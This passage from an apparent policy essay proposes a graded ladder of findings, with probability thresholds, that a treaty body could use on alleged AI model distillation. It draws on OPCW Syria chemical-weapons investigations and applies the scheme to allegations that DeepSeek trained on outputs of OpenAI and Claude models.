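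The calculation does not have to decide the case. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a statistician and an English High Court judge, defend probabilistic reasoning in two family cases against criticism by the Court of Appeal. They argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradictions, but do not regard a Bayesian approach as sufficient or even necessary for good fact-finding. *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* takes a similar position and offers judges a checklist for examining their own reasoning. One error on the checklist is neglecting dependence between pieces of evidence.

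The treaty body could work in a similar way. Its members would write down their reasons, then do the calculation. If they had written that the case was clear but the calculation gave 59%, they would have to find out why the two differed. They might have assumed a wrong number or forgotten that the evidence against the company was not evidence against the state.

### A ladder of findings

The treaty body needs more than two possible conclusions, because the evidence will often be good enough for one purpose and too weak for another. Chemical weapons investigations in Syria already separate some of the questions. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission determines whether somebody used toxic chemicals as weapons, and its Investigation and Identification Team then looks for the perpetrators (OPCW, 2024). The team concentrates on incidents in which the mission found "use or likely use" (OPCW, 2026). Governments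 could therefore establish that an attack had happened before they argued about who was responsible.

A distillation treaty could have four findings. The thresholds follow the stages proposed earlier, and the wording is only a sample.

| Finding | Threshold | Sample wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved question | 25% | "The information raises a question about the training of [student] that the body cannot yet answer." | Confidential notice, questions, and orders to preserve logs and training records |
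| Credible concern | More than 50% | "It is more likely than not that [developer] trained [student] on outputs of [teacher]. This is not a finding of breach." | A confidential order for access to records and weights |
| Breach by a company | 75% for the first three elements together | "Clear and convincing evidence establishes that [developer] trained [student] on outputs of [teacher] without authorisation. It does not establish that [state] knew." | Publication, and a deadline for the state to investigate, stop any continuing training and report |
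| Breach by the state | 75% for all four elements together | "Clear and convincing evidence establishes that [state] knew of this training by [date] and allowed it to continue." | Publication, a demand for a remedy, and sanctions if the state misses the deadline |

A company cannot breach a treaty to which it is not a party. "Breach by a company" is shorthand for a finding that the company did what the clause forbids its home state to allow. Many readers will take the phrase as a finding against the state, so the sentence about what the state knew belongs in the same paragraph as the finding.

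Publishing a finding against a company also gives its government formal notice of any training that continues.

The body should name the standard of proof it applied. In 2017 the head of the joint UN–OPCW investigation into Syria told the Security Council that the findings rested on "sufficient evidence of a credible and reliable nature" (UN News, *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons*, 2017). A reader cannot tell from that phrase how sure the investigators were.

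The accuser should also say which innocent explanations it considered. The team that attributed a 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqib to a Syrian air force helicopter reported finding no sign that "rogue units or individuals" were responsible, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). Private developers ordinarily act without the government, so the accuser has to provide evidence that the government was involved.

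In the original worked case, the body would publish a finding that the company committed a breach, which has a probability of 85%. The probability that the state had a part in it is 59%, so the body would record a credible concern and could order confidential access to the responsible ministry's records.

### DeepSeek at the end of 2025 and in late 2026

No treaty covered DeepSeek's conduct, so this application assumes that the model clause was in force and covered DeepSeek's models. The percentages are rough judgments about the public file. Each row after the first assumes that the facts above it are true, except where it combines them.

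| | End of 2025: OpenAI's models and R1 | Late 2026: Claude and later DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs obtained in volume | 60–80% | 85–95% |
| Used in training | 50–60% | 60–75% |
| Obtained and used | 30–48% | 51–71% |
| State knew and allowed it | 10–30% | 40–60% |
| Whole charge | 3–14% | 20–43% |
| Finding on the company | Unresolved question | Credible concern |
| Finding on the state | None | Unresolved question at most |

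By the end of 2025, several parties had alleged distillation, but there was little evidence. Nobody had published a count of the exchanges, and contamination could explain why R1 resembled OpenAI's models. The most useful step at the time would have been an order for OpenAI and DeepSeek to preserve their records, and an unresolved question would have been enough to justify it.

By late 2026 the evidence that DeepSeek had obtained Claude's outputs was much stronger, because Anthropic had published counts of exchanges and traced some of the accounts to particular researchers. The access was almost certainly unauthorised, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

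Anthropic's February disclosure also contains evidence of purpose. Besides using Claude as a grader, the people behind DeepSeek's accounts asked it for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these alternatives were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This reading is plausible, and examiners could test it by putting the same questions to DeepSeek's models and comparing the replies with Claude's.

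The 2026 evidence comes from two separate cases. The best evidence of access concerns Claude, but Anthropic did not name the student model in its February disclosure. The best behavioural evidence, from preliminary tests by Rawat and colleagues, concerns o1 and R1, for which OpenAI has not published its logs. A treaty body cannot combine evidence of access from one case with evidence of resemblance from the other, because the clause requires both for the same teacher and student.

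The September advisory supplies little of the missing evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs from Claude models, but some of their dates are impossible, and part of their information may have come from Anthropic. The agencies' judgment that the state was "likely" aware and the American complaint in Chengdu raise the estimate of the state's knowledge, but they fall well short of showing that an official knew how DeepSeek trained a particular model.

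A credible concern would allow the treaty body to order access, and the order should address the missing link. Anthropic would have to say which DeepSeek version it believes learned from Claude and submit a sample of the exchanges with the metadata it used to attribute them. DeepSeek would then have to give neutral examiners that version's weights and fine-tuning data. If the examiners found Claude's answers in the data, the body could publish a finding against the company. If they found none in records they had good reason to trust, the case would drop to an unresolved question or lower.
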